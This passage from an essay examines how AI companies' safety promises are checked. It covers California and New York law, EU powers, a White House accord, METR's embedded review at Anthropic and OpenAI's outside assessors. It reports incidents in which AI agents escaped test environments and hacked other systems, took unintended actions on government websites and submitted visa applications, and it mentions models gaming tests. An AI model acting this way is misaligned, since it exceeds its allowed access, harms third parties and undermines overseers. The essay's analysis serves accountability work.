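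The scores also can't show whether the commitments changed anything. Companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, compared with 45% for those that signed in September. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices already fitted the commitments better. The comparison of journals that did and did not endorse CONSORT had the same weakness.

The Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from AI, used public evidence and a company survey to grade seven companies on 33 indicators in its July 2025 index. Anthropic got the best overall grade, a C+, and no company got better than a D for its plans to control AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. Companies can disclose unpublished facts in the survey, but their answers are still self-attestations. Some are easy to check. OpenAI, for example, named the outside testers to whom it said it had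 given early and final versions of its model o3, so any of them could have contradicted it.

### What the law adds

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. Its strictest duties fall on companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must publish a safety framework and follow it. If they make a material change to the framework, they have 30 days to publish the new version and explain why. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days.

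The law also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about a company's compliance with its framework. It exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, which protects honest mistakes but makes violations harder to prove. Only the state's attorney general can seek a penalty, which can be up to $1 million per violation.

Companies still write their own frameworks, so they can make vague promises, which are easier to keep than precise ones. In February 2026, OpenAI and a watchdog group, the Midas Project, disagreed over what the wording of OpenAI's framework required. OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that it treated as highly capable in cybersecurity. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had left out safeguards against misaligned behaviour that the framework required at that level. OpenAI replied that the framework required them only if a model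 could also work autonomously for long periods, and that it had complied with the law. The Midas Project could compare the framework with the account of the model because both were public, but it could not take the matter to court itself.

The penalty is also small. For a company just above the revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue, and for the largest developers it is a far smaller share. Defence contractors face much larger payments under the False Claims Act, which also rewards whistleblowers. SB 53 protects employees who report dangers but doesn't pay them. A company may worry more about the publicity from a lawsuit than about the fine.

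New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties and is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. It gives companies 72 hours to report a safety incident and allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The federal government relies on cooperation. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) describes a June 2026 order under which companies can give security agencies early access to the models most capable of cyberattacks. The order doesn't let the government block a launch.

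The EU has stronger powers because it can gather evidence itself. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce their models' risks. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine their providers, as The Next Web reported that month in *The EU can now inspect AI models*. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also fine a company for giving incorrect or misleading answers to its questions.

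Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported in December 2026 that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as early as that month. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. The Next Web reported in *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks* (October 2026) that some lawyers argue the Act's research exemption covers such testing. If they are right, the Commission's powers would be weakest during development, when outsiders can also see the least.

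### The White House Accord

In September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the Trump administration's name for AI), which contained four commitments but no dates. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that on 3 December the companies agreed on dates with the administration's AI task force. By 31 December each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for technical controls.

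The companies also promised to have minimum standards for those controls in place by 31 January 2027. The standards are meant to ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", as quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. By the same date, each company "will aim" to have an independent committee of its board review compliance with the Accord.

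It is easy to verify that a company has hired an auditor, but this is as little evidence of its conduct as a completed checklist is of how an experiment was run. The pledges are voluntary, and Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. None of the published deadlines covers making the findings public either. Each company hires its own auditor, as factories in Gujarat did when auditors hid most of their violations, although the pool of AI auditors is much smaller and public attention is much greater.

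The government can still apply pressure. In October the task force told AI companies to report incidents and warned that it would not tolerate "a failure to take responsibility" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, links the task force's first action to an incident in which an Anthropic model submitted visa applications during testing. This pressure gives companies a reason to take the Accord seriously, but they can't know in advance which failures the government will respond to or how.

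### METR inside Anthropic

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give outside evaluators continuing access like that of an employee so they could verify whether the company kept its safety commitments. He compared them to the supervisors who work inside some banks. A month later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had started. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six received company equipment, workspace and the use of internal tools.

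Anthropic chose METR but doesn't pay it. METR relies mainly on donations. It refuses money from AI companies and donations from employees of the leading ones, but accepts large amounts of free model use. Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that METR publishes its own findings and that Anthropic can't veto them. Anthropic also uses SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators.

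Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the first large assessment took eleven weeks and the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people. METR staff held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on tests, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They were very uncertain, and would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

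How much AI speeds up AI research matters for safety because faster research could leave people less time to notice and fix problems. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic stated that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that METR read, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but that a true figure above two was plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

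METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its mid-July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic's public statement was therefore not clearly false, and SB 53's exemption for reasonable statements would probably cover it. However, the statement omitted a doubt that readers needed to know about and could not have discovered from the public report.

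Readers still can't examine most of the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information and removed most of what METR had found most informative. Anthropic's stated reason was that competitors could use the confidential details to speed up their own work. METR was free to state its main conclusions, to report that Anthropic had made redactions, and to describe where they affected its findings. Without those rights, a reader could have mistaken the remaining evidence for all of it. The public now relies on METR's word instead of Anthropic's. That is an improvement, because METR has less to gain from a reassuring answer, but outside experts can't repeat the analysis.

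Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff and too little independence, and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges notes that an accountant with comparable ties to a client would have to step aside.

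The objection about authority is the strongest. A bank supervisor works for a regulator that can order a bank to change, while METR can only publish what it finds. METR refuses payment, which removes the motive that corrupted Gujarat's auditors, but it needs Anthropic's permission to keep working there, and wanting to keep that access could influence an evaluator much as a fee would. So far its published work does not look lenient. METR criticised the support for the February report, disagreed with Anthropic about the early warning threshold in August, and told readers how much the company had redacted. But these examples can't show what METR would do if a finding threatened a major release.

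### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI had used outside testers since GPT-4. They ran their own tests on early versions of a model, so they learned how it behaved but little about how the company trained it or used it internally. On 12 September 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match Anthropic by letting embedded evaluators work with employee-level access. Ten days later, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reported the company's principles for assessors, which include time for OpenAI to fix problems before anyone publishes them.

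OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from 16 November, names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the assessors. OpenAI selected them and agreed a separate scope with each. They can publish their own conclusions, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. The protocols also cover disputes, conflicts of interest, and attestations in discussions with employees.

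The assessments differ a good deal in scope. Apollo Research is sending six people for four months to examine whether models try to subvert human control during training, testing or internal use (*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own tests for behaviour such as deception and manipulation. Checking the tests is useful because a company can honestly report that a model passed a test that was too weak to reveal a problem.

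Many safety researchers told NPR that the programme falls far short of what OpenAI had promised (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors and thinks the pilot plausibly meets the Accord. But the pilot doesn't provide the employee-level access that Altman pledged, and OpenAI's announcement did not mention that pledge. Critics could notice the shortfall within days because the pledge was specific, whereas the Accord is much harder to break because it is worded more loosely.

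If assessors may examine only one set of tests, a clean report tells readers nothing about the rest of the company. Apollo Research therefore insisted on the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. Delaying publication is easier to defend, because disclosing a security flaw before the company has fixed it could help attackers. But the assessors should then describe the flaw as they found it, or readers will learn only about the repaired system.

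The table compares the three arrangements.

| | Auditors under the Accord | METR at Anthropic | Assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | No minimum in the published deadlines | Similar to an employee's | An agreed scope for each assessor |
| Who chooses and pays | The company hires its auditor | Anthropic chose METR, which takes no payment | OpenAI chose all four, and METR takes no money from AI companies |
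| Publication | No deadline for publishing findings | METR publishes without a veto | Assessors publish, possibly after a delay |
| Redaction | No published rule | Any non-public information, but METR can disclose that it happened | Confidential information, but Apollo Research can explain the limits of its work |
| Stated consequence of a bad finding | None beyond a planned board review | Publicity | Publicity, after time for a fix |

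### What the checklist evidence predicts

The earlier trials suggest that companies' documents will improve faster than their conduct. SB 53 requires a framework, and a company can add a missing paragraph to one at any time, just as authors in the PLOS ONE trial could add details of animal housing. Longer risk reports and more complete frameworks would be weak evidence that a company tests its models better. It would be stronger evidence if a company delayed a release or added a safeguard because of a test result.

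Checks should also have more effect when they come before a decision is final. The Nature journals' editors checked the form while authors still needed their approval. METR published its review of Anthropic's mid-July models on 5 November, too late to affect how the company handled them over the summer. Embedded assessors could raise a problem earlier because they are present while staff make decisions. But none of the announced arrangements requires their agreement for a release, so a company can release a model despite their objections.

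Safety claims are also often much less specific than the oath that worked best in the tax game. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) warns that talk of auditing AI companies is premature because they don't make structured, standardised claims that someone could cleanly verify or refute. Researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to undermine human control, and a model may score well on a test only because it learned to pass in training. Cotra, who works at METR but writes in a personal capacity, wants companies to publish more of the underlying evidence so that experts can debate it.

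A checker with enough access can establish whether a company ran a promised test on the final version of a model. It is a matter of judgement whether the remaining risk is "low", and METR and Anthropic can look at the same private data and disagree in good faith. No checklist item in the earlier cases was this hard to check. Checks on AI companies will therefore probably work best for the procedural promises in a framework and worst for its most important conclusion, that the remaining risk is low.

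In other respects, the comparison is too pessimistic. PLOS ONE would have had to check thousands of animal papers a year. Only six companies signed the Accord, and assessors could examine all six in depth for less than the planned certification of defence contractors would cost. But researchers couldn't learn much from randomly assigning six companies to different rules, so the effect of embedded assessors will remain harder to measure than the effect of a journal's email.

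An author who hides AI editing risks one paper, while an AI company that hides a dangerous capability could face lawsuits, EU fines and the loss of government goodwill. The company also has far more to gain from a fast release. Liability still depends on someone discovering the breach, so it makes inside access more valuable and doesn't replace it.

AI companies have also revealed problems that outsiders were unlikely to find. In October 2026, Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's August report contained alarming information that the company did not have to disclose. In September, OpenAI shelved the planned release of a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it fell short of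 the company's standards in alignment tests (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*). Holding back a finished model is a costly change in conduct, and the checklist trials gave no reason to expect it from a company judging itself.

These cases show that companies sometimes follow their own rules, but not how often they fail to, because we know only about the incidents they reported and the model they withheld. Mowshowitz likewise calls the August report reassuring only if Anthropic was not leaving out the worst. The companies were also under pressure from regulators and the press, so the frameworks may not be the only reason they acted.

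Companies may not remain open about incidents either, because the Commission reportedly plans to investigate the ones that disclosed escaped agents. Investigating is reasonable, since the incidents harmed other people's systems. But if companies that stay silent face no inquiry, their competitors will learn that silence is safer, as many authors have already concluded about declaring AI use. Regulators could reduce that incentive by penalising concealed incidents much more heavily than reported ones, but this would again require someone inside the company who can find out what it concealed.
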